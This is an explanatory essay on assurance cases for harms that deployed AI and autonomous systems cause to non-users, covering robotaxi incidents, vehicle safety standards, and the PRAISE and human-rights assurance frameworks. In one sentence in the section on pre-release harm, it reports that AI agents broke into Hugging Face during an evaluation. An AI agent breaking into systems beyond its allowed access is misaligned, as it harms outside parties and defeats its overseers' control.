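# Assurance Cases for Harm to Non-Users and Society from Deployed AI Systems

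## What an assurance case is and who counts as a non-user

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. The property is usually safety, in which case engineers call the argument a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and developers of self-driving vehicles and general-purpose AI models have since adopted the method. Their products affect many people who never chose to use them, such as a pedestrian in front of a robotaxi, a teacher whose face a pupil puts into a pornographic image, or a translator whose rates fall. How far an assurance case can support claims about such people is still an open question.

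### The parts of a case

An assurance case differs from a file of test results because it contains an argument. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a safety case has to show an outcome, that the system is safe enough, and a checklist of good practices does not do that. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

An assurance case has a few basic parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. The context specifies which system the claim covers, where, and for what use. Evidence consists of test data, calculations and field records, and the argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the main claim, usually through narrower claims. An assumption is a statement that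 the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step between them.

Suppose a company wants to run delivery robots in one town. No amount of testing could prove that the robots never injure pedestrians, and one minor injury would disprove it, so in practice the company will claim that the risk of injury is acceptably low. It then sets out the context: a 40-kilogram robot moving at walking pace on the pavements of the town centre, in daylight, with a remote operator who can stop it. The case does not cover the same robot on an icy hill.

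Next the company has to break the claim into narrower ones. An obvious way is to list how a robot could hurt someone and argue that each danger is under control. Say the list has three entries: the robot runs into a pedestrian, someone trips over it while it waits at a door, or it blocks the pavement and a pedestrian steps into the traffic. Each entry gives a separate claim. For collisions, the claim might be that the robot detects a pedestrian in its path and stops before contact, and the evidence might be the logs of 5,000 trials at a test site. The whole argument depends on the list being complete, which is a big assumption when the people at risk are strangers in a street.

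Now a reviewer notices that every trial used an upright adult dummy. Toddlers and people kneeling to tie a shoe are shorter, so although the logs are genuine, the step from them to a claim about pedestrians in general fails. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) warns that it is too easy to challenge valid evidence when the fault lies in how the author used it. Other defeaters would count against the claim itself, such as a hospital record of a broken ankle, or against the evidence, such as the discovery that a third of the trials ran on old software. The company can answer with new trials, a narrower claim, or an argument that the doubt is mistaken. If it has no answer, the claim about collisions fails and the main claim loses its support.

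A real case may contain hundreds of claims, so authors often draw it as a diagram, most commonly in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Rectangles hold the claims, which GSN calls goals, with the main one at the top. A parallelogram holds the strategy, the reasoning that links a claim to the narrower ones below it; for the robot it would read "argue over each way a robot could injure a pedestrian". A circle cites an item of evidence. Context goes in a rounded box at the side, assumptions in an oval marked A, and justifications, which explain why the author chose a claim or strategy, in an oval marked J. An arrow with a solid head runs down from a claim to whatever supports it, and one with a hollow head runs sideways to the context. A hollow diamond under a box marks a line of argument that the author has not yet developed. Dashed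 arrows show challenges, and a cross over a box or an arrow shows that a challenge has defeated it. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath the claim they are attached to, so one doubtful assumption near the top can undermine the case more than a dozen weak tests at the bottom. The Safety-Critical Systems Club points out that drawing the diagram does not make the argument true.

### From reactors to language models

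The method began with a 1957 fire at Windscale, in the north of England, in a reactor used to make plutonium. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, although the inspectorate's remit at first excluded Windscale itself. The nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). The idea was that a regulator should set the goal and the operator should show how it meets that goal, since the operator knows the plant best and detailed rules lag behind the technology.

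Safety planning began to pay more attention to people outside industrial sites after a chemical plant exploded at Flixborough in 1974. The explosion killed 28 people and injured 36 on the site, and there were another 53 casualties off it (Wilkinson, *Safety Cases*, 2002). An expert committee's recommendations included using planning controls to keep vulnerable populations away from hazardous plants, preparing emergency plans for the surrounding area and warning the public. From 1984, British regulations required manufacturers to write safety reports on major hazards. The safety case tradition has therefore considered outsiders for some fifty years, but those outsiders lived at a known distance from a fixed site.

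The offshore oil industry was late to adopt safety cases. The Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea was destroyed on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people, and the public inquiry under Lord Cullen endorsed the method. The regulations that followed in 1992 require the operator of each installation to show that it has reduced the risks from major accidents as far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) makes clear that these are risks to "personnel", and few other people are near platforms in the North Sea.

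Autonomous vehicles share public roads with many non-users. UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles and similar products, first appeared in 2020, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, centered on a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

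Safety cases for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, followed from 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) records that the UK government's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme that year, and that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety policies. The paper comes from the older engineering tradition and argues that AI safety cases leave out part of it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made over years, and the fact that it passed its tests is one part of the case. The new cases tend to start when the model is finished, and rest on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour and found none.

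For non-users, the change of subject matters at least as much as the change of timing. Habli and colleagues observe that work on these models examines what a model can do, apart from any particular place of use, and deals almost exclusively with large-scale dangers such as biological weapons. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. They intend this threshold only as an illustration, and they chose to write about catastrophic risk. Still, a developer could meet an objective of this form even if its model helped to hurt people one at a time every day.

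The context can also change. Lee and colleagues point out that when a company builds a product on another firm's model, the supplier may change the model without notice. The assurance case then no longer describes the system in use.

### Three routes to a non-user

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. This is an example of the direct route, in which the system's own behaviour injures someone. The delivery robot is another. Assurance cases for this kind of harm are the closest to traditional safety engineering. Their claims concern how a machine behaves in given surroundings, and their evidence comes from trials, simulations and crash records.

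Users can also cause harm through a system. A man can feed a colleague's holiday photograph into an image generator and get a sexual picture of her without anything malfunctioning. The Safety-Critical Systems Club defines an assurance case as an argument that a system "will operate as intended", and the generator did what its user intended. The developer may have intended something different, and should make that clear in the case. To protect the colleague, the case has to include a claim that names the harm to her, and the argument for that claim has to cover what people will try, how often the safeguards stop them, and what they could have done with other tools. Unlike hazards in a chemical plant, some users look for ways around the safeguards. The work on AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons concerns the same route to harm, but with far more victims per act.

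The remaining route is diffuse harm, in which many small effects add up to a large one. A single delivery robot might make a passer-by step aside once. Several hundred of them, run by four companies, might lead a man with a walking frame to stop going to the shops, though no log would show a collision. Each company could have a sound assurance case for its own fleet, but nobody would have one for the combined effect of the fleets on people using the pavement. Effects on wages or public trust can also build up this way. They are harder to assess because they have many other causes, so any claim about them depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the system.

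A product can cause harm in more than one way. When a user generates fabricated sexual images of people, each person shown is harmed. If enough of these images circulate, people who were never pictured may also keep their photographs, or themselves, out of public view. An argument that the generator refuses most requests for such images is directly relevant to the first harm but only indirectly to the second, because when requests are very numerous, even the small share it fulfills may be enough to change how people behave.

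### Why non-users are a special problem

Whether someone is a non-user depends on how the harm reaches them, not on whether they have an account. When an official uses AI software to score bids for a public contract, the official is a user and the firm that loses the contract is a non-user. A patient whose doctor consults a treatment recommender is also a non-user, though the patient may well benefit and the doctor can ask for consent. A subscriber to an image generator is a non-user when she appears in an image that someone else generates. The literature does not always define non-users this way. Habli and colleagues, for instance, list the general public whose safety is at stake as users.

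The distinction between users and non-users matters because a user has at least some chance to weigh the risk and walk away. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot has no such chance, and the company cannot ask everyone who might one day pass by. Nor can it simply offset the risk against the benefit, since the customer gets the benefit while the pedestrian has to deal with the robot in the way. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) judges whether a system is acceptable by whether any affected group could reasonably object to its use, which means asking who gains, who loses and who carries the remaining risk. Some non-users do gain. For example, a robotaxi that drives better than the person it replaces makes everyone on the pavement safer. But the developer has to show the benefit to non-users separately,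 because a high average benefit across everybody does not establish that they gain.

Evidence of harm to non-users is harder to find because a company's records are mostly about its customers, such as their orders, ratings, refunds and cancellations. A pedestrian appears in them as an obstacle, if at all, and a woman shown in a fabricated picture appears as an uploaded file. Evidence is easier to get for driverless vehicles, because new UN rules require them to carry a device that stores safety-relevant data and require manufacturers to monitor and report on performance after release. An image generator has no such recorder where the harm happens, which may be in a group chat on another company's service a week later.

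Non-users often cannot complain about harm. The help button is inside an app they do not have, and someone ranked last by an automated system may never learn that the system was used. A low number of complaints from non-users is therefore weak evidence that few were hurt.

Wilkinson writes that British safety-case regimes commonly involve the workforce, partly because an unsafe installation affects workers directly and partly because they know what happens in practice. Workers on an oil platform, for example, can tell whoever writes the case that a valve sticks. Passers-by have similar knowledge of delivery robots, such as which corner the machines always block, but no one has a list of passers-by to consult. The case therefore omits the defeaters they could supply and looks stronger than it is.

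### Two meanings of "third party"

In law and insurance, the third party is the outsider who gets hurt, such as the pedestrian whom third-party motor insurance pays. Writers on AI assurance more often mean an outsider who checks the system. Buhl and colleagues use "independent third party" for an auditor who reviews the safety case, and Porter and colleagues write of assurance cases informing "third party approval". Lee and colleagues use the term for both accredited assessors and the firms that supply the underlying models.

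Because "third party" is ambiguous, a developer can mislead people by truthfully announcing third-party approval of a system that nobody it endangers has approved. It is clearer to call the person harmed a non-user, the outside assessor an independent evaluator, and the firm that provides the model a supplier. An independent evaluator does not bear the risk and may depend on the developer for access or fees.

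Non-users still have a large stake in the evaluator's competence. Wilkinson argues that a regulator must be competent for anyone to trust its judgement, and that this matters perhaps most for the people whom the installation may affect. Someone walking past a delivery robot will not read several hundred claims and the test logs that support them, and has to rely on someone else having done so.

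## Finding the people and interests a system can harm

A reviewer can check only the claims in an assurance case, and its author has to decide what counts as harm before writing them. For example, a robotaxi that cannot classify an object ahead might stop in its lane and block a fire engine. The robotaxi has hit nobody, and its designers meant it to stop. If the author defines harm as injury from a faulty vehicle, the case needs no claim about this event, and nobody has to count how often it happens. The author has to consider the people waiting for the fire engine only if the definition covers any serious loss to anyone.

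### Harm and loss in the vehicle standards

Developers of self-driving vehicles draw on three main standards. The oldest is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise its definition of harm as physical injury or damage to persons. If a car crushes a bicycle whose rider has jumped clear, the damage to the bicycle does not count as harm. The standard also addresses only hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems, meaning a failure or behaviour the designers did not intend (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018). It therefore covers a steering computer that fails on a bend, but not a vehicle that correctly carries out a bad design. A new edition of the standard was in draft in October 2026, so these terms may change.

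ISO 21448 covers vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them is broken. ISO (2022) gives the example of a vehicle that cannot process an uncommon road sign because the specification left the sign out. The standard replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" in the definition of a hazard, which brings design gaps and sensor limits into scope. However, it keeps the older definition of harm, so only injury to a person counts as a loss. It also excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse of the vehicle.

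UL 4600 uses the word loss instead. A loss is any "substantive adverse outcome", including damage to property or the environment and the injury or death of animals or people. This definition covers the bicycle, and it would also cover a fuel spill in a stream. The standard also looks at the total risk from the vehicle and everything that supports it, while engineers who follow the ISO standards tend to assess one hazard at a time. But whoever writes the case decides how much risk is acceptable. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) announced with the first edition that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no requirements for ethical decisions about releasing a product. The writer can also leave out a harm such as twenty minutes of blocked traffic by judging it too slight to be "substantive".

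### What happened in San Francisco

Koopman and Widen compared these definitions with things automated vehicles had done on public roads, many of them in San Francisco in 2023. These incidents are useful because someone affected by each one regarded it as a safety problem, though they are too old to show how well robotaxis drive today.

Emergency crews in the city at first reported 55 cases in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. No report definitively showed that anyone was harmed, but the crews lost time and attention that they needed for the emergencies. In other cases from the collection, robotaxis dragged emergency tape and fallen power lines down a street, and one drove into a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete.

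Eleven of the 74 reports (15%) came from around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Koopman and Widen also describe it as one of the busiest places for emergency response in the United States, so the count may partly reflect the number of emergency trips there. One cannot say whether the vehicles caused more trouble per trip there than elsewhere without knowing the district's share of fire-engine trips or robotaxi miles, but the explanation makes little difference to someone there who is waiting for an ambulance.

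Robotaxis also stopped in groups. In August 2023, a concert apparently overloaded the mobile network, and a line of vehicles stopped on a street that had nothing to do with the concert. Stopping was sensible for each vehicle individually. ISO 21448 calls this a minimal risk condition, the state a vehicle adopts to reduce risk when it cannot finish a trip. An engineer who analyses one vehicle will therefore record the stop as a remedy and miss how a line of stopped vehicles affects the street.

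Another of their examples is more a forecast than an incident. Riding in a human-driven car is far more dangerous than taking mass transit, so if robotaxis are only as safe as human drivers, passengers who switch from trains to robotaxis take on more risk. If enough of them switch, the transit system loses money and may become less viable, and people who never wanted a robotaxi may end up in cars too.

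The table below classifies these events by a literal reading of the definitions. The first entry is an injury, included for comparison. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked, struck the pedestrian and stopped. The robotaxi then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled towards the side of the road with the person underneath.

| Event | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 | Koopman and Widen's proposal |
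|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi drags a pedestrian | Only if something malfunctioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robotaxi delays a fire crew | No, if it stopped as designed | Doubtful: the vehicle itself injures nobody | If the author treats the delay as substantive | Yes |
| Many robotaxis stop at once | No, if they stopped as designed | Doubtful: a stop counts as a way to reduce risk | If the author treats the blockage as substantive | Yes |
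| Reports cluster near one poor district | No | No | The single events, but not the pattern | Yes, as a pattern of losses |
| Passengers leave safer public transport | No | No | Unlikely: the risk has to come from the vehicle | Yes, as a cost to society |

Even the narrowest definition of harm includes physical injuries, so it would cover the extra deaths in the public transport example. These deaths are left out because no vehicle behaves incorrectly. An author who widens the list of losses but not the list of causes will still miss them.

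Koopman and Widen propose broader definitions of loss and risk. A loss is any adverse outcome, including "negative societal externalities", regardless of who is to blame. Risk covers patterns of losses as well as single ones, and depends on how important the consequences are to stakeholders. Safety then means meeting a set of constraints that come from those stakeholders, rather than minimizing a single total. One constraint could be a better overall safety record than human drivers, which the industry calls positive risk balance. On its own, that constraint would allow automation that cut a city's annual road deaths from 100 to 50 but raised the number of pedestrians killed from 20 to 40.

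Koopman and Widen doubt that reading the existing definitions generously would work as an alternative to replacing them, since a company that mainly wants to comply has every reason to choose the cheapest reading. That seems right, but their own definition does not specify who the stakeholders are, so a company could satisfy it with a short list.

### How to search for affected groups

System safety, a branch of engineering pioneered by Nancy Leveson, can help with the list. It treats accidents as the product of how machines, people and organisations interact. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, stress that accidents can occur when no component has failed, which fairly describes the strandings. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's work to AI and adopts her definition of a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss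 when the conditions around it are at their worst. A robotaxi stopped in its lane is a hazard in this sense because, although it usually only delays a few drivers by a minute, it could block a fire engine on its way to a burning building.

To apply these ideas, a developer can start the search for non-users by drawing a boundary around the system. Dobbe would include conditions that contribute to accidents and that the designers can partly control. One of his examples is software that predicts where crimes will happen. An engineer who looks only at the model can adjust its outputs until they pass a test for bias. A wider boundary includes the police who act on the predictions. They may make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and those arrests can become training data for the next model, so the residents belong in the analysis too. For a robotaxi, the mobile network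 is an example of a hard case. The company cannot stop a concert from overloading the network, but it can decide what its vehicles do when the signal drops, so the network belongs inside the boundary.

The author can then go along the boundary and list who is there, who depends on what happens there, and whose work the system needs or replaces. UL 4600 helps somewhat, since its scope mentions occupants, pedestrians, other road users, people off the road, cargo handlers, maintenance staff and inspectors (UL, 2023). But it includes them because they may add to the risk or reduce it. A woman with chest pains whose ambulance is stuck behind a robotaxi does neither, so the author has to add her, along with bus passengers and the owner of the wet concrete.

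After listing a group, the author also has to work out how the system could harm it. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. It used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill a patient was. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had explicitly worried about bias but didn't see that it could arise this way.

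Dobbe lists four ways control of a process can go wrong, which can serve as a checklist: a harmful action, a missing action, an action at the wrong time, and an action that goes on too long or stops too soon. Robotaxis have failed in most of these ways. One moved off with a pedestrian underneath it. Another had a green light and did not yield to a fire engine crossing on red with its siren on. The stranded vehicles stayed in place too long.

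The author should also ask whether anyone running the system would find out about the harm. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and a risk classification system played a part. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes or vehicles. Dobbe argues that a model of the process should have included the effects of a false accusation on a household's finances and health. The designers would then have had grounds to insist on a proper way to contest the verdict.

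Some routes to harm are hard to see from inside the company, so the author has to ask the people on the list. San Francisco's fire department, for example, wrote the reports that made it possible to count 74 incidents, and its crews could probably have predicted some of them. Dobbe wants vulnerable people and communities to take part in both design and operation. This is rare in practice, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) lists the shortage of ways for the most affected communities to take part among the field's significant gaps. Some groups are also easier to consult than others. A fire department has a chief, a budget and a reporting form, while tenants in the Tenderloin may have none of these. If the author consults only whoever answers the email, the case will mostly cover the fire department's concerns, so it should state who took part.

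It should also state what the author left out, and why. A robotaxi company might exclude its effect on bus services because it cannot separate that effect from those of rival fleets. The entry could add that the city's transport authority holds the passenger figures and has agreed to monitor them, and that the company will reopen the question if its fleet passes 1,000 vehicles. Dobbe similarly argues that, for conditions designers do not control, the analysis is incomplete until it also covers the institutions around the system and who is responsible for what. If a reviewer finds that the transport authority does not know about the arrangement, that is a defeater.

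### Harm before release and behind the product

The period a case covers also matters, because a case that starts at release leaves out the risks to outsiders during testing and evaluation. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe. The test driver had been looking at her phone, but US crash investigators, whose findings Dobbe quotes, also pointed to Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of test drivers and its failure to deal with the complacency that automation breeds. Even UL 4600, which appeared two years later, leaves out road tests of prototypes to the extent that their safety depends on a human supervisor, according to UL. In July 2026, OpenAI agents harmed an outsider during evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

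Other people are harmed by the work of building the product. To train a vehicle to recognise a street, workers draw boxes around pedestrians and cars, trace lane markings and label images pixel by pixel. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026) reviews research and reporting on the people who label data for AI. It describes how some Chinese technology companies recruit them in Kenya through WhatsApp groups and pay as little as $5.42 for a day of up to 12 hours. These workers have no formal contracts and do not know which companies employ them. The scope of UL 4600 mentions training data as a source of error in the vehicle, because the data may be inaccurate, incomplete or biased, but it does not mention the labellers' working conditions.

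Coldicutt and colleagues cite an estimate that 80–90% of AI's energy use comes from running models, although people often associate it with development. The harm from this electricity use therefore grows as more people use the product, and it is concentrated in particular places. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI ran 33 methane-burning turbines for its Colossus supercomputer in a poor, predominantly Black community with historically high rates of pollution-related illness. Local campaigners estimate that the site increased the city's smog by 30–60%. Because they oppose the project, an assurance case would need air measurements from before and after the turbines began running.

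Coldicutt and colleagues call for "end-to-end" assurance across the whole supply chain. A developer could already support some claims about its supply chain. If it hires the labelling firm itself, it can obtain the payroll records and have an independent evaluator interview the workers. A company that builds on someone else's model often cannot find out who labelled the data, and it should record that as unknown in its case. The company may answer that labour inspectors and environmental permits already deal with such harms, as they do for laptop makers. If so, the case can cite the inspection, and a reviewer can check whether it covered the people who labelled the data.

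### Can a case cover too much?

The list now runs from a pedestrian to a gas turbine, and an engineer may well object that a case this broad proves nothing. Claims about bus fares, smog and firefighters' time need different experts and different kinds of evidence. A reviewer who has to read all of it has less time for the braking tests. And a claim such as "the service does not harm society" is too vague for any evidence to settle. Koopman and Widen concede much of this, accepting that analyzing every hazard in the wider system is typically beyond the scope and resources of a vehicle's safety engineers.

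One way around the problem is to turn a broad worry into a narrow rule. A robotaxi company can require its vehicles to leave the travel lane whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is near, even if the software estimates no risk of a collision, and to avoid a street where another robotaxi is stuck. Engineers can test both rules, and the company does not have to model the city's emergency services. But someone has to think of fire crews before anyone can write a rule about them, so this approach reduces the work of analyzing harms but not the work of finding out who might be harmed.

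UL 4600 contains a useful principle for harms that no rule covers. A developer may exclude something from the operating domain, meaning the conditions for which its engineers designed the vehicle. According to UL, the exclusion "creates an obligation" to argue that it does not itself result in unacceptable risk. For example, a company may declare that its vehicles do not drive in snow, but snow can still start falling during a trip. The case therefore has to show that a vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow, and that such stops will be rare enough in the city where it operates that the added risk from stopped vehicles is acceptable.

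This answers the objection well, though UL's examples concern snow and unpaved roads. Applying the principle to groups of people goes beyond the standard, which puts ethical questions out of scope, and is harder to do well. Weather records show how often it snows, but a company that excludes bus passengers or data labellers may have no comparable record, and nobody may be measuring the harm it leaves out. If the company excludes a harm because it is small, it should be able to produce a figure. If it does so because the city is dealing with the harm, a letter from the city would help.

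## Arguing that each affected group is treated acceptably

After identifying whom a system may harm, an assurance case must still establish how well the system has to treat them. A high average benefit can hide the losses of one group, such as taxi drivers. Porter and colleagues designed PRAISE ("principles-based ethics assurance"), an argument pattern that requires a separate account of what each group gains and risks. An argument pattern is a reusable template of claims and reasoning steps for building cases for particular systems.

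### How the PRAISE pattern works

The main claim is that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. Porter and colleagues take this to mean that the people the system affects could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Arguments about benefit, harm and human autonomy each produce a table with entries for the groups concerned. An argument about justice then compares the tables across groups and directly supports the main claim. The principles behind all four arguments come from medical ethics.

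The paper starts with benefits. For each group, the case has to state what kind of benefit the system brings, how likely it is, how much it matters to that group, and how the company will check that it lasts. If a company says its robotaxis will make pedestrians safer, it needs crash data to show that this is likely, and it may have to ask pedestrians how much the improvement matters to them. Promises count for little, and the paper quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

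The harm argument has the same structure, but considers the severity of harm instead of the size of the benefit. It covers many more kinds of harm than the vehicle standards do, including anxiety, loss of privacy, discrimination and lost work. The claim is only that the system causes no *unjustified* harm. A risk may be justified because it is small and improbable, because the people who bear it also benefit, or because the benefits in that context override it. The last reason could reintroduce the averaging, so the pattern needs a further argument about justice.

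The autonomy argument concerns people close to the system. The system should not deceive them or push them into behaviour they would not endorse, and it should respond to the features of a situation that they consider relevant. They should be able to consent to the system or opt out, and to stop it or get out of its way if it malfunctions. Because a pedestrian cannot consent individually to every vehicle on the street, Porter and colleagues accept that a trustworthy regulator may consent on people's behalf. This is a large concession, since most non-users will never consent in any other way.

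In the justice argument, the author compares the tables to argue that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are shared equitably, taking account of existing injustices between the groups. To support this claim, the author has to remove certain unfair combinations of risk and benefit, check that the system does not entrench inequality, and then bring together specialists and representatives of the affected groups to agree on changes. The participants use reflective equilibrium, a procedure from the philosopher John Rawls. They go back and forth between their intuitions about the case, ethical principles, and practical facts such as costs and laws, and adjust the plan until they can all endorse the result.

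Transparency supports the other arguments, because anyone who checks them needs information about how the system works and why its makers made decisions such as their choice of training data. The standard for this information comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. It should be true, relevant, clear, and neither too little nor too much. A company that published 10,000 pages of test logs with no summary would not meet this standard.

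### A robotaxi service at a railway station

Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area. The table below draws on their examples for four of the groups.

| Group | Benefits | Residual risks |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier travel, possibly lower fares | Injury, anxiety, loss of privacy |
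| Pedestrians | Safer streets, if the vehicles drive better than people do | Injury, stress, cameras that film them, poorer detection of people who are rare in the training data |
| Residents | Cleaner air, if the vehicles replace more polluting ones | Loss of privacy, longer journeys to reach affordable transport |
| Human taxi drivers | Little beyond any improvement in road safety | Loss of fares or jobs |

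Each entry is a claim that needs evidence. Cleaner air, for example, depends on which journeys the robotaxis replace. If most passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a tram, the residents may get no benefit.

The choice of rows also matters. In their list of people at risk, Porter and colleagues group taxi drivers with pedestrians and residents as "other individuals" in the area. If the author kept them in one row, the safer streets and cleaner air would seem to make up for the lost fares, although the drivers who lose fares are a small part of the group that gets those benefits. The author may need to split the other rows too. Someone whose wheelchair does not fit in the vehicle gets none of the convenience listed in the passengers' row, and low-income residents may have to travel further for an affordable ride if the new service displaces the old ones.

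### What a group could reasonably reject

Someone will object to almost any new service, so PRAISE tests whether each objection is reasonable rather than giving every objector a veto. Porter and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who imagines people looking for terms that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. A taxi driver who simply wants no competition would fail this test. He would have a much stronger objection if he were losing his home so that each passenger could save two pounds. The participants would still have to compare that with the objections to refusing the service, such as those of a blind man whom it would allow to travel alone.

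Rawls proposed a different device, the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose without knowing what position in society they will occupy. Porter and colleagues consider it less practical for a real meeting because participants, such as taxi drivers, cannot be expected to forget their own positions.

Porter and colleagues rule out some arrangements before any negotiation starts. Following Hansson, they hold that no group should bear risk and gain nothing, and that a group at risk that gains very little should receive compensation. They also hold that people at immediate risk should not have their autonomy unduly constrained. The developer can try to fix such a problem by changing the system, its use or its surroundings. If that fails, the working assumption is that deploying the system would be wrong.

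This can change the decision about pedestrians. Suppose human-driven taxis injure ten pedestrians a year in the area, and the robotaxis replacing them would also injure ten. A company that compared only total harms and benefits would deploy, because passengers get cheaper rides and pedestrians are no worse off. Under PRAISE, the company could not deploy yet, because pedestrians would bear a risk from the service and, assuming the air does not improve, get nothing in return. It would first have to lower the robotaxis' speeds until injuries fell, or pay for better crossings.

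That may be too strict. A pedestrian who faces the same danger as before is no worse off, and it is not obvious that she could reasonably reject a change that helps others. The rule does not specify whether to measure risk against zero or against the risk from existing traffic, so the case should give both figures. If cheaper rides bring more vehicles onto the streets and injuries rise to twelve, she has a good objection by either measure.

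The requirement to compensate matters most for taxi drivers. They gain from safer roads too, so they do not bear only risk, but slightly safer roads are a minimal benefit to someone who has lost half his income. Porter and colleagues suggest retraining or redeployment. A council that followed the pattern would therefore give permission only if such a scheme were funded, and the case would need evidence that drivers found work, not just that they attended training.

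The company may reply that nobody compensates taxi drivers when a new tram line opens, and that competition usually hurts rivals without wronging them. The objection is serious because a literal reading of the rule would also protect the shareholders of a competing taxi firm. The best answer is probably that an equitable distribution takes existing inequalities into account. A driver still paying off his car has a stronger claim than a national company, but the pattern does not establish how much stronger.

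### Connecting the groups to the machine

A table of benefits and risks is of little use if the engineers never see it, so the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument connects it to their work. Habli and colleagues put the PRAISE argument at the top and support it with a safety argument for each system involved, covering the equipment, the people who work with it and the conditions in which it operates. The next level down contains arguments about the AI models inside the system. A model trained for one purpose, such as detecting pedestrians, needs a different argument from a general-purpose language model, and whoever writes the case can link the two if a company adapts a general-purpose model for a narrow job.

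One example traces a potential harm to a non-user, the patient, back to the model. Doctors could use an AI system to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden dose changes can be dangerous. The original model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. After the engineers changed the inputs and added a penalty for large changes during training, the model's rate fell to 8%.

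The new figure is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so the remaining difference also has to be reported back up in the patients' entry in the table of residual risks. The figure compares doses, and whether patients would recover more often is a separate claim.

The robotaxi's poorer detection of some pedestrians can be handled in the same way. The entry in the table becomes a required detection rate for each group, and then a requirement on the training images. The harm to taxi drivers can't be translated into technical requirements like these, because no improvement to the camera will restore their lost fares. Evidence about the drivers has to come from employment records or the terms of the council's licence, neither of which appears in a conventional safety argument.

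Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. They illustrate one that uses interviews and other structured discussion to draw up social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. In their example, a robot that helps people dress, the rules mostly protect the privacy, dignity and choices of the person being dressed. A developer would have to adapt the method considerably for people who never meet the robot's designers and may not know the robot exists.

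### Starting from rights instead of shares

PRAISE compares what different groups receive, whereas a human rights approach starts with what each person is entitled to, regardless of what others gain. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) sets out such an approach in a proposal for the Council of Europe. A project team does an initial risk analysis, involves the people affected, assesses the impact on their rights, and then builds an assurance case to show what it has done about the problems it found.

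The impact assessment breaks severity into scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (how far those people can be restored to their earlier position). Death is irreversible, while economic loss has "low" remediability, meaning that people can overcome it only with serious difficulty and lasting effects. Stress has "medium" remediability. By these ratings, a taxi driver's lost income is harder to put right than a pedestrian's anxiety, though a safety engineer might leave both out.

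Leslie and colleagues also ask teams to consider cumulative effects. One customer-service chatbot may displace few workers, but many similar products together could affect the right to work. PRAISE has no comparable step, so a case that follows it could leave out the combined effect of several robotaxi fleets on drivers.

The most important difference is that Leslie and colleagues do not let compensation replace other ways of dealing with harm. They use an order of preference common in impact assessment: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore people to their earlier position, and then compensate them. Under PRAISE, the robotaxi company could take the drivers' work and go straight to a retraining scheme. Under the human rights framework, it would first have to look for ways to avoid taking the work, perhaps by running only when few taxis wait at the station. If that was impossible, it could expand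 the fleet slowly and then pay for any remaining losses.

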